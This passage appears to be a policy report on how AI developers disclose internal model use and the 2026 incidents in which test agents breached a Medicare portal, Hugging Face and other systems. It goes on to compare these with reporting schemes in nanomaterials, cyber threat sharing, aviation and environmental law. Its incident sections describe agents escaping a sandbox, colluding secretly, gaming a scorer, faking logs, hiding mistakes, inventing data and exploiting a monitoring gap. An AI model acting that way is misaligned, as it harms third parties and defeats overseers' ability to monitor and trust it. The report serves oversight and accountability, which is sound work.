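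The companies could not veto the final report, and METR called this an improvement on earlier arrangements. But each company could withdraw silently before approving the use of its private information, and each could remove or anonymise that information. METR mentioned these removals only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It set a fairly high bar for challenging them, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment. It explained that its work depends on good relationships with the companies. METR's openness about these terms helps readers judge the report, but a government relying on it would not know what the companies had removed, or whether another company had joined and then withdrawn.

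xAI was not among the participants. One of the few public statements about its own use of its models comes from Elon Musk, who wrote that Grok would "literally read every post and watch every video" to decide what to show users. Kwon and Casper cite it as an example of high-stakes internal use.

The table compares these voluntary disclosures with Charnock and colleagues' four categories.

| Company | Capabilities | Usage | Safety mitigations | Governance |
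|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Comparison of two unreleased models with Mythos 5 | Main tasks, number of agents, share of research that Claude leads | Share of actions that monitors check, block and pass to humans | Regular risk reports; a 24-hour test period before wide internal use of Mythos Preview |
| OpenAI | A mathematical result and the ability to work for long periods | Some research tasks, including debugging training runs | Design of monitors; tests based on past failures | Pause and return of one model; policy for staff who raise concerns |
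| Google | Benchmark scores for released models; more given to METR | Share of new code that AI wrote in 2024; more given to METR | Information given to METR | None found |
| Meta | Information given to METR | Information given to METR | Information given to METR | Promise to summarise internal risks "as appropriate" |
| xAI | None found | Musk's remark about Grok | None found | None found |

Even Anthropic and OpenAI, the two most open companies, leave out important items. Neither seems to have published the share of changes to its training systems that a human expert reviews, although Charnock and colleagues consider this one of the easier questions to answer. This share matters more as models write more of the code. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, so a government would want to know how much of it a person had checked.

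### How long disclosure took

Companies rarely publish when staff began using a model. Outsiders can at best find the latest date by which internal use must have started and measure the time from then to the first disclosure.

| Model | In internal use by | Disclosure | Shortest possible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | About 20 May 2026, when OpenAI announced its mathematical result | 20 July 2026, account of its failures and the pause | About two months |
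| Anthropic's Model 2 | 15 July 2026, the last day the risk report covers | 14 August 2026, risk report | 30 days |
| Models that four companies showed to METR | 16 March 2026, when the assessment ended | 19 May 2026, METR's report | 64 days |

The starting dates come from OpenAI's account, The Next Web's report on Anthropic and METR's description of its assessment. The intervals measure slightly different things, because the public already knew that OpenAI's model existed, and some of the models METR examined may have become public before its report came out. Officials may also have heard about any of these models earlier in private.

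All three intervals are shorter than 90 days, so a quarterly reporting rule would not necessarily have produced the information sooner. But the intervals are minimums, and the true delays could be much longer. The intervals also cover only models that companies eventually chose to disclose, and some models may never become public.

### Reporting at release or on a fixed schedule

Release is a poor time for companies to report how they use a model internally, although the simplest way to report it would be to add a section to the system card they already publish then. Staff are hurrying to finish the product and its tests, and they are likely to rush any report that could delay the launch. The information also comes after the model has done some of its riskiest work inside the company, and after a thief could have stolen it. A model like Model 2, which Anthropic does not plan to release, would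 never trigger a report.

Charnock and colleagues propose a separate report every 90 days, or sooner if a company's use of internal models changes significantly. Officials can easily see when a company has missed a fixed date. A report triggered by a change would bring important news faster, but only if the company notices the change and judges it significant. Frequent triggers could also make companies rush their reports, as they do at a launch. To limit the burden, Charnock and colleagues favour basing each report's length on how much the risk has changed, so a company could mostly reaffirm its previous report after a quarter with little change. California already requires quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use.

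The share of research that Claude led at Anthropic rose from under 1% to 26% between the company's two regular risk reports of 2026, which came out in February and August. Anthropic also published a separate risk update on Mythos Preview in April, but its policy allows up to six months between regular reports, and the August report was a month out of date when it appeared. With the same delay, a model that staff began using just after one report's cut-off date might not appear in a regular report for seven months. Reporting every 90 days would reduce the longest wait to about four months.

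Reporting on a fixed schedule works only if officials can still use the last report to learn about current models. This is a reasonable assumption while progress is gradual and safeguards leave some margin for stronger models. If AI research sped up sharply, even three months between reports could be too long. Requiring a report before each new internal use would solve this in principle, but companies retrain and modify internal models continually, so it would often be unclear when a new use had begun.

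### Why companies keep this information private

Anthropic has been fairly open about why it withholds information. In its April update on Mythos Preview, the company said it had removed text that could help people misuse AI, or that would reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit. It gave its technical staff the full text, promised some outside reviewers access, and said it would ask reviewers whether the redactions were appropriate. This is a useful check, though Anthropic still decides what outside reviewers see.

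Trade secrets are a good reason to keep some details from the public, but a weaker reason to keep them from officials. A rival that learned about a model's family or a shift in computing use could work out, well before the launch, that a new model was coming.

The security risk of disclosure depends more on the level of detail. A company can usually explain how it trains a model to behave well without revealing a particular weakness, but a precise description of the monitors that watch the model could help an attacker, or the model itself, evade them. Charnock and colleagues propose sending those details through the secure channels auditors already use.

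Confidentiality helps less when a company fears that officials will find its practices inadequate. Stix and colleagues suggest that governments could offer something in return, such as access to energy or help with security. A company might then accept some scrutiny it would otherwise avoid, but it would still have a reason to present its practices favorably.

The remaining objection is the cost of writing reports. Charnock and colleagues did not estimate this cost, but they expect most of it to come at the start, when a company must list its internal models and set up a reporting process. After that, it could reuse much of what it already writes for system cards and safety reviews. A company also needs a list of its models to supervise them, so not all of the expense is due to disclosure.

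## How companies reported the AI agent incidents of 2026

Several of the worst AI incidents that became public in 2026 happened during internal training and testing, when outsiders see least. AI agents broke into other organisations' computer systems while working on tasks their developers had set. Reporting such an incident is a harder test of voluntary disclosure than publishing a system card, because the report doesn't help sell a product and the company may be held responsible for what happened.

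### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

The Australian case has the most detailed public record. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament on 23 November 2026, after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, compiled a timeline from the documents.

In June, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products. The company had asked the model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia, according to its statement in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). When the model struggled to find the figure, it broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with statistics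 on Australia's national health insurance. It ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote files to the server. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records.

The prime minister's office heard about the breach three months later.

| Interval | Dates (Australian time) | Days | Who could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's record of it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 | OpenAI or Services Australia, by detecting it |
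| From OpenAI's record to its email | 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 | The Australian government |

Some reports date the breach to 18 June because it was still the 18th in the United States. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, and TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the discovery to 11 August.

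For the first 54 days, neither OpenAI nor Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, knew about the breach, so a legal deadline for reporting would have made no difference in that period. OpenAI found the breach only because it had started reviewing old training and evaluation records after its agents attacked another company, Hugging Face, in July. If the law had required a report within 72 hours of discovery, Services Australia would have learned of the breach about 26 days earlier.

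#### Why OpenAI waited 29 days

ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported that OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts". This explanation has some merit, because a company that reports every suspicious record will send officials many false alarms, and OpenAI was searching through billions of runs.

OpenAI took extra time to make the notice accurate but still got an important detail wrong. Its email said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its public statement of 28 September lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. Before that statement came out, officials had repeated the original assurance in a written submission to Gallagher.

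The delay also left a security flaw open. According to OpenAI, the model had got in without a private account or password, so an attacker who found the same flaw could have used it. Services Australia took the portal offline on 15 September, 34 days after OpenAI had recorded the problem. A warning in August, even one sent before OpenAI had worked out everything the model had done, would have let the agency take the portal offline much sooner.

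OpenAI also chose a poor channel, sending its email to an address where members of the public report security weaknesses. *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a blog post relaying the Guardian's reporting, adds that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met acting prime minister Richard Marles in September and did not mention the breach. Altman may not have known about it, which would mean the company had not told its chief executive that one of its models had broken into a government system.

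#### The government's nine days

OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 a.m. on Thursday, 10 September, in an inbox that staff checked once a day. They found it about 36 hours later, on Friday afternoon, and began validating the flaw on Monday. On Tuesday they confirmed it, told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, and closed the portal. Gallagher's advisers received a briefing on Thursday, and the prime minister's office heard on Saturday.

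Services Australia had rated the incident as low in impact, which helps explain the pace. The rating was reasonable by the usual standards of computer security, which measure the harm done, because the portal held no patient records. But the incident mattered mainly because an AI agent had broken into a government system without anyone asking it to, and a rating based on the sensitivity of the data gave officials no reason to treat that as urgent. Services Australia had not contacted the country's AI Safety Institute by Saturday, when one of Gallagher's staff asked about it and warned that "we will get asked when they were advised".

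The timeline in the documents also shows that the Signals Directorate contacted OpenAI's Australian team on 16 September and that Services Australia held several discussions with the company on 19 September. This corrects the Guardian's early report that Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September.

Officials were not eager to publicise the breach either. Garrett McDonald, the agency's chief information security officer, told the minister's office that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without "mutual agreement". Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, 97 days after it happened and at least five days after his office learned of it.

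#### Other government websites

OpenAI's review also found activity on three other Australian government websites. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that, at the announcement, Marles described these contacts as "entirely normal" and said they involved only public information. Four days later, however, OpenAI said that agents had used an exposed access key to query a Victorian health reporting system, and that it was unclear whether all the information they obtained should have been accessible. It said agents had also tried and failed to get past access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. By 6 October, the number of affected sites had reached at least five.

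Marles had to describe these contacts before he had a full account of them. Services Australia was better placed because it could compare OpenAI's description of the Medicare breach with its own server logs, and was doing so by 18 September. The organisation that owns the affected system can therefore check part of a developer's report, once it knows where to look.

#### Two lessons from the hearing

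OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee on 6 October that the company's response "was not good enough" and that OpenAI had learned it was "better to inform even with partial information", Information Age reported. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not emailed the agency.

This testimony supports both critics and defenders of voluntary disclosure. OpenAI reported the breach to the government late, through the wrong channel and with a mistake. But it did report it, although the breach was unflattering and Australia was still considering whether to make such reports compulsory. Officials would probably not have found the breach themselves, so a company determined to hide it would very likely have succeeded.

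OpenAI has since blocked live internet access in these research environments and gives models stored copies of web pages instead. It also says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and alerted staff. If both measures work, they could shorten the 54 days much more than a reporting rule would.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, publicly disclosed an attack on its systems on 16 July 2026. OpenAI did not find out until four days later that its own agents had probably carried out the attack between 11 and 13 July, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which it published in August.

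OpenAI then released information in stages. In late July, it disclosed that models under test had escaped from an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face. According to MeriTalk, it later said the models had also used exposed credentials to enter accounts on four other services. A talk at Black Hat, a computer security conference, gave further details. OpenAI published its 38-page technical report on 26 August, 37 days after it had identified its agents as the likely attackers.

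Publishing early, partial statements and then a fuller report is a sensible way to disclose an incident, and is closer to what Kwon later recommended than OpenAI's conduct in Australia was. Outsiders still learned little from the final report about why the company made its decisions. The commentator thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, found one important new fact in the report and thought it left most questions open.

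#### What the outside reviewers found

OpenAI had also invited three outsiders to investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems. METR took no payment. The three spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), appeared on the same day as OpenAI's.

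They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had been taking a computer security test and were trying to fool the software that scored it. They seem to have carried out the attack mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Some had also altered records of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts the reviewers evaluated contained at least one successfully faked action, although the faking was on a small scale.

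This was much more than OpenAI had told the public in July. The case is good evidence that an invited review can reveal what a company's own account leaves out, including facts that embarrass the company.

#### What the review left out

OpenAI set the terms of the review and, according to Greenblatt (2026), defined its scope as 7 to 13 July. The published report lists its period as 26 June to 13 July, but the reviewers concentrated on the final week. The agents had used unauthorised message boards since May, and OpenAI's own infrastructure remained compromised after 13 July. *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, in The Indian Express, points out that OpenAI's report covered the whole two months in less depth.

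The reviewers did not examine how OpenAI had investigated the incident, or establish when the company first knew that its agents were misbehaving. The missing date is probably the most important gap for a government. If OpenAI missed the message boards for two months, it needs better monitoring. If staff saw them and let the tests continue, the company knew about a loss of control and did not report it. A reporting law would help much more in the second case.

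OpenAI could redact the report. The reviewers wrote that the company had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they had noted it, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. But a redacted passage could still matter to a question outside the reviewers' scope.

The reviewers also had too many records to read themselves in the time available, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the OpenAI models that had taken part in the attack. They did not notice it lying but were not confident that they would have caught it, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). Wijk said the AI analysis was "very credulous" and that the agents' own reasoning often swayed it. A government inspector with a legal right to the same records would also need trustworthy tools and plenty of time.

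METR has since said that a fuller investigation would need to establish which models and safeguards were involved, whether the agents deceived people, and whether particular training runs had caused the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's estimate that this could take weeks or months, though a narrower inquiry could establish the basic facts sooner. One narrow inquiry took six days.

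#### A second review with tighter terms

METR and Redwood carried out a separate review of OpenAI's internal monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. Each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on devices that OpenAI supplied. The researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported the results on 22 October, 72 days after the review ended.

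The researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose what it had removed.

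OpenAI had good reason to keep the details of a vulnerability secret, at least until it had fixed the flaw. Hiding the fact that it made redactions is harder to justify, because a note saying that the company had removed something would not help an attacker. Without such a note, readers can't tell a complete summary from a heavily edited one. METR and Redwood expect future evaluations to be more transparent.

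### Senator Hawley's inquiry

Josh Hawley, the Republican chair of the Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation on 9 September. In a six-page letter to Altman that drew on the invited review, he complained that the reviewers had been unable to question the internal model involved in 95% of the attack activity, and that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" about it.

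His most serious accusation was that OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving and "let the evaluations continue anyway". The review did not establish what OpenAI knew at the time. The Indian Express wrote that the agents had hacked through several systems for two months without anyone realising. Both accounts could be partly true if some employees saw warning signs but did not understand how far the behaviour had spread.

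Hawley asked for answers to 16 questions by 1 October, along with a full timeline, incident records, internal communications and the agreements that governed the reviewers' work. The requests cover most of what the invited review left out. OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment from Reuters, and it seems not to have publicly answered Hawley's questions by early December. Commenting on the review, a company spokesperson told reporters that OpenAI had invited the researchers into its offices.

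A senator's letter cannot compel an answer without a subpoena from Congress, so the inquiry still depended partly on OpenAI's cooperation. Its future is also uncertain because Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, will chair the full Senate Homeland Security Committee in the new Congress, and Hawley would normally lose his subcommittee chairmanship with the change of party. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reported that Hassan plans an early hearing on AI risks to homeland security and critical infrastructure, but she may not have taken up Hawley's questions.

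### Disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the earliest incidents to April, at least three months before the disclosure. In one case, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

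Meta reported an incident on 5 August. Google confirmed one in September, after the press had reported it. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI disclosed their incidents months after they happened.

The table sets these cases beside OpenAI's. "Unknown" marks dates that neither the companies nor the press reports used here have established.

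| Event | When the company knew | First notice to those affected | Notice to a government | Public disclosure | What prompted disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Medicare portal, 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 10 September, to a public inbox | 24 September, by the prime minister | OpenAI's review of old records, then the government's announcement |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face, 11–13 July | 20 July for the attack; unknown for earlier misbehaviour | Hugging Face already knew by 16 July | Unknown | 16 July by Hugging Face; late July by OpenAI | The victim's announcement |
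| Anthropic: three organisations, from April | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July, by Anthropic | No outside trigger known |
| Meta: date unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 5 August, by Meta | No outside trigger known |
| Google: date unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | September, by Google | A press report |

Anthropic and Meta showed the most initiative in this comparison, because neither seems to have waited for a victim or a journalist to reveal its incident. But both disclosed within three weeks of Hugging Face's announcement, when reporters and officials had begun asking about rogue agents. They may have found their incidents by checking their records after the attack, as OpenAI did in the Medicare case. Or they may have known earlier and decided that the news would do less damage once a competitor had suffered worse. Distinguishing between these explanations would require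 knowing when each company discovered its incident.

Governments should be most concerned about the fourth column. The Medicare incident is the only one with a known date on which a company told a government, and in that case the government was the victim. The companies may have briefed officials privately about the others, as Anthropic did about Mythos Preview. If they did, the public record doesn't show when or how much they said.

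### OpenAI's rules for reporting its own incidents

On 16 September, OpenAI published reports on six incidents and a procedure for future cases, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Misalignment here means behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. Any employee can flag a possible incident, and the safety and alignment teams then investigate and decide whether to make it public.

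OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. It has set no fixed timetable for complex cases, including those that affect other organisations, but promises an initial notice "as soon as possible".

The deadlines would be a great improvement on past practice. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists when OpenAI discovered several of the six incidents:

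- 9 August, 38 days before publication: an unreleased model inserted unrelated instructions into summaries of its tasks.
- 9 July, 69 days before: models inserted instructions into their summaries to hide mistakes or misbehaviour.
- 25 May, 114 days before: a model used an exposed access key without permission, failed to get the figures it wanted and invented some.

One of the incidents took place in October 2025, about eleven months before the public heard of it. OpenAI used to wait until it had several cases to publish together, but it now intends to publish individual cases promptly, even before it has fully corrected the behaviour.

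The framework's weakness is that it gives the most serious incidents the loosest deadline. OpenAI itself said the Hugging Face attack would have gone on the slow track. The Medicare breach probably belonged there too, because it affected another organisation. OpenAI had emailed Services Australia six days before it published the framework, but Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* noted that the announcement did not appear to mention the breach.

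Companies have good reason to delay publication while an outside system still has an unfixed flaw, since an early announcement could help criminals exploit it, but this doesn't justify a delay in telling the system's owner. OpenAI could set a deadline of a few days for privately notifying those affected and a national cyber agency, and leave the publication date open. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Australian committee that his company would notify authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner". Such a promise is easy to check afterwards if the company also records when it discovered the incident.

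In September, OpenAI said it was still working on proposals for reporting such incidents to the US government. Its framework is mainly a promise to the public, and the company decides which cases qualify. The reports describe individual examples, and OpenAI warned readers not to treat them as evidence of how often its models misbehave.

### Incidents that nobody disclosed

The known cases show that an agent can break into a government website without the government noticing, and that a developer can know about it for a month before telling anyone. They can't show how often either happens, because undetected or undisclosed incidents are missing from the record.

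OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents by early October, and the public knows the names of only a few of them. METR had separately documented 44 incidents across several developers. These counts probably measure different things, so adding them or treating either as a total would be a mistake.

The missing cases also make disclosure look faster than it is. Suppose AI companies had two incidents on the first day of every month in 2026, and disclosed one after a month and the other after a year. By 31 December, the public would have heard about eleven incidents, all with a delay of one month. The true average delay would be six and a half months, but none of the slow disclosures would have been made yet. The delays in the table may be short for the same reason.

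Comparisons between companies are just as unreliable. OpenAI has disclosed more than its competitors, but it has also searched harder since July. In the week before the Australian hearing, it said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data with some 7,000 dedicated processors. At the hearing, Orr testified that Anthropic had looked for unauthorised contact with Australian government systems and found none. The committee had no simple way to judge how thorough that search was. A developer that never searched could truthfully report finding nothing, and it would look the safest in a ranking by number of incidents.

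The discovery of one 2026 incident also depended on the discovery of another. OpenAI found the Medicare breach when it reviewed its old records, which it did because its agents had attacked Hugging Face. If Hugging Face had not detected the attack, OpenAI might have begun that review much later, and Australia might still not know that an agent had entered its portal. If companies regularly searched their past records and reported the dates and scope of those searches to a government, discovery would depend less on victims noticing attacks.

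Governments can find some problems without the companies' help. In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. In less than 12 hours of testing per product, they got past each one's safeguards and obtained information usable in an attack. The GAO agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials to compare the products, and the companies described work to strengthen their safeguards. The investigators needed no permission because anyone could use these products, but they could not have tested the internal models behind the Medicare and Hugging Face incidents this way.

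## Results of voluntary and compelled reporting in other industries

Nobody can count the AI incidents that companies have not disclosed. In some other industries, officials or researchers have had a separate list of what companies could have reported, so they could estimate how much went unreported.

### An appeal for information on nanomaterials

In January 2008, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies for information about the nanomaterials they made, imported or used. Nanomaterials have structures of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, which can make them stronger or more reactive than the same chemical in larger pieces. Those properties might also make some of them harmful, but EPA didn't know enough to judge. Governments are in a similar position with frontier AI, a new technology whose hazards are uncertain and whose developers hold much of the evidence.

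The Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program had two parts. The basic part asked companies for information they already had and gave them six months to send it. The in-depth part asked them to sponsor new safety tests. To promote the programme, EPA approached more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations and gave presentations at more than 30 meetings.

By December 2008, 29 companies and associations had sent information on 123 materials, and four companies had agreed to the testing. EPA compared an earlier batch of these submissions with a commercial database of nanomaterials for sale and an inventory of consumer products. EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009) estimated that about 90% of the nanomaterials likely to be on the market had not been reported.

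The result looks better if each chemical counts only once, regardless of size or shape. EPA identified 91 existing chemicals that companies were probably selling in nanoscale form, and the submissions covered 28 of them. For 13 of those 28, companies had described only research samples, so the programme had confirmed commercial production of 15 of the 91 chemicals, or 16%.

These percentages are rough because the database and the inventory both relied on unverified claims from manufacturers, and EPA included foreign suppliers whose materials might never have reached the United States. The submissions also included four commercial chemicals that were in neither source. Even so, the 90% estimate would have to be very wrong for participation to have been good.

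Most submissions described the material, its uses and the precautions companies took, but very few included studies of toxicity or of what happens to the material in the environment. Many companies may never have run such studies, so their absence doesn't prove that companies hid bad results. EPA concluded from the response to the in-depth part that most companies were not inclined to test voluntarily.

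EPA nevertheless called the programme successful so far, because it had produced useful information that the agency would not otherwise have obtained in less than a year. That was probably true, but a government that judges a voluntary scheme by the information it received will nearly always find something to praise. EPA knew how much information it was missing only because it checked. A similar British scheme had received 11 submissions since September 2006.

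### The compulsory rule that followed

EPA made reporting compulsory in January 2017, eight years after the interim report. EPA (2017) said it issued the rule to fill some of the gaps the voluntary programme had revealed. Under the rule, *Chemical Substances When Manufactured or Processed as Nanoscale Materials* (EPA, 2017), companies must report each material's identity, production volume, uses and likely exposure, and any health and safety information they have or can reasonably obtain, but they don't have to run new tests. Companies with annual sales below $11 million are exempt, as are small quantities made only for research.

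Few companies reported under the rule. EPA had expected 285 reports a year but received 27 in the three years to August 2023, according to its *Chemical-Specific Rules under the Toxic Substances Control Act Section 8(a)*, a 2024 request to renew the rule's paperwork approval. Only 37 manufacturers and processors had reported since 2017, not many more than the 29 companies and associations that had volunteered within a year.

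Some of this has innocent explanations. Each material needs only one report, and companies did not have to repeat what they had already told EPA. The rule took effect on 14 August 2017, according to EPA's *Control of Nanoscale Materials under the Toxic Substances Control Act*. Companies already making reportable materials had to file within a year of that date, so their reports came before the three-year count began. EPA's forecast may also have been far too high. In the renewal request, the agency replaced the forecast with the actual count but did not estimate how many companies should have reported. Without that estimate, nobody can tell whether most companies had nothing to report or were ignoring the law.

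The duty to notify EPA before making a chemical new to the US market seems to have worked better. EPA has identified more than 275 nanomaterials in such notices since 2005. The two duties cover different substances, so the totals are not directly comparable. But a company that needs EPA's review before it can lawfully start production has a much stronger reason to file than one already selling its product.

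The voluntary programme also helped EPA enforce this duty by leading the agency to several companies that needed to file notices for their carbon nanotubes and fullerenes.

### Sharing information on cyber threats

A voluntary scheme can also decline after it has attracted participants. CISA, the US civilian cyber defence agency, runs Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), which began in 2016. Companies and government agencies use it to exchange technical signs of a cyberattack, such as the internet address of a malicious server.

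The Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General (DHS OIG, 2022) reported that the number of participants outside the federal government rose by 13% during 2019 and 2020, but that CISA made limited progress in improving the information's quality.

The number of participants in CISA's threat-sharing programme fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and the number of shared indicators fell by 93%, according to a later inspector general's report quoted in The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve threat sharing program issues*. CISA had no strategy for recruiting and keeping the organisations that supplied the data.

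The inspector general attributed the 93% fall largely to one federal agency that stopped sharing over unspecified security concerns. The fall is therefore weak evidence that companies had become unwilling to share, but better evidence that a scheme is fragile when it depends on a few large contributors. The recovery also depended on one contributor, a private participant that supplied most of the increase from about 1 million indicators in 2023 to more than 10 million in 2024.

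Legal protection did not prevent the decline. The Cybersecurity Act of 2015 shields companies from lawsuits over information they share properly under it, but sharing still takes time and money. A company that gets little of use in return may reasonably stop.

### Why pilots report their own mistakes

The best-known successful scheme began after the crash of TWA Flight 514 in December 1974, which a shared warning might have prevented. A United Airlines crew had a similar incident that October, but United did not share the warning outside the company. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in May 1975, and NASA took over receiving the reports in 1976.

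According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA realised that pilots would not trust a reporting programme run by the body that punished them. The FAA still pays for the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), but NASA runs it and has no power to fine a pilot or suspend a licence.

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how a report moves through the system. For a pilot who has, say, flown at the wrong altitude, it works like this:

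1. The pilot sends NASA a written account, with a name and contact details on a separate section called the identification strip.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. If it describes an urgent hazard, NASA can warn the organisation that is able to fix it, without identifying the pilot.
3. An analyst may telephone the pilot to clarify details. NASA then returns the strip to the pilot and deletes its own copy of the information on it.
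4. NASA removes any other identifying details and adds selected reports to a public database. It destroys the originals.
5. If the FAA learns of the mistake from another source, the pilot can produce the strip as proof of having reported it. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate.

A pilot who wants immunity needs proof of having filed a report, but if NASA kept a file of names, investigators could ask for it. NASA therefore returns the strip to the pilot, who then holds the only proof.

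The immunity does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or conduct that shows a pilot to be unqualified, and it is unavailable to anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. The pilot must also report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when he or she should have noticed it. A pilot who waits to see whether anyone else noticed may lose the protection. The immunity is valuable to pilots because other people, including air traffic controllers and the rest of the crew, often notice violations and can file reports of their own.

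The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. By the end of that year it had received more than two million and issued 7,436 safety alerts, or about one for every 278 reports. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted marking so that crews would not mistake a closed area for an active one.

Linda Connell, then director of NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, told the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA, 2012) that the programme had never broken a reporter's confidentiality in 36 years. She also credited it with the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation and tasks at critical stages of a flight. Connell had reason to present her own programme favourably, but pilots would probably not have kept reporting in large numbers if the Federal Aviation Administration had regularly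 used their reports against them.

#### Why the reports cannot give incident rates

NASA knows how many reports it receives, but not how many incidents happen. Suppose pilots make 1,000 runway errors in one year and report 10% of them. The next year they make 800 errors and report 15%. The number of reports rises from 100 to 120 even though errors fell by a fifth.

Publicity, an easier form or a fear of enforcement can change the share of incidents that people report, and the amount of flying also affects the number of reports. ASRS received 107,879 reports in 2019, 65,656 in 2020 and 106,087 in 2023. The pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic in 2020, so these figures do not show that flying became safer and then more dangerous. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, an unsigned reference page, criticises the common mistake of treating the database as a statistically valid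 sample.

Confidentiality encourages people to report, but it also makes their reports harder to check. Once NASA has removed the names and destroyed the originals, an investigator who doubts an account can't go back to the pilot. NASA accepts this loss because it uses the reports to find hazards, which can be confirmed in other ways. For example, anyone could go and look at the marking in Los Angeles to confirm that report.

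### Companies that report their own violations

ASRS relies on individuals, who mostly report honest mistakes. Under its Audit Policy, the EPA makes a similar offer to companies, reducing the penalties for those that find, disclose and correct their own violations of environmental law. Their position is closer to that of an AI company deciding whether to report an incident to a government that might punish it.

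Economic theory predicts that companies will report violations when they expect officials to find out anyway. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) tested this with a comprehensive data set on the use of the US Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy. Organisations that had recently undergone an inspection or another enforcement measure were more likely to report their own violations. Immunity from prosecution for disclosed violations also increased reporting.

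Another study, *Corporate self-policing and the environment*, found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased disclosure. It compared all 551 companies that disclosed a violation under the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 others, and concluded that regulators could do relatively little to encourage disclosure.

The choice of comparison group may explain part of the disagreement. The 551 other companies had not used the policy, but officials had caught each of them breaking a law during the same period. Officials catch many violators through inspections, so these companies had probably been inspected more often than a typical company. That would make inspections look less effective at encouraging disclosure than they are. On balance, Short and Toffel's result is more persuasive, but a few extra inspections may not lead every company to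 disclose its violations.

The kind of violation that companies disclosed matters as much as the number. The study of 551 companies found that they were likely to use the policy to disclose reporting violations, such as failing to file paperwork, and less likely to use it for unlawful emissions or permit breaches. Pfaff and Sanchirico's *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) reaches a similar conclusion and explains why a company might prefer not to look for serious problems. An internal audit creates documents about a violation and makes employees aware of it, and a disgruntled employee may then tell the regulator. The company can end up at greater risk than if it had not known.

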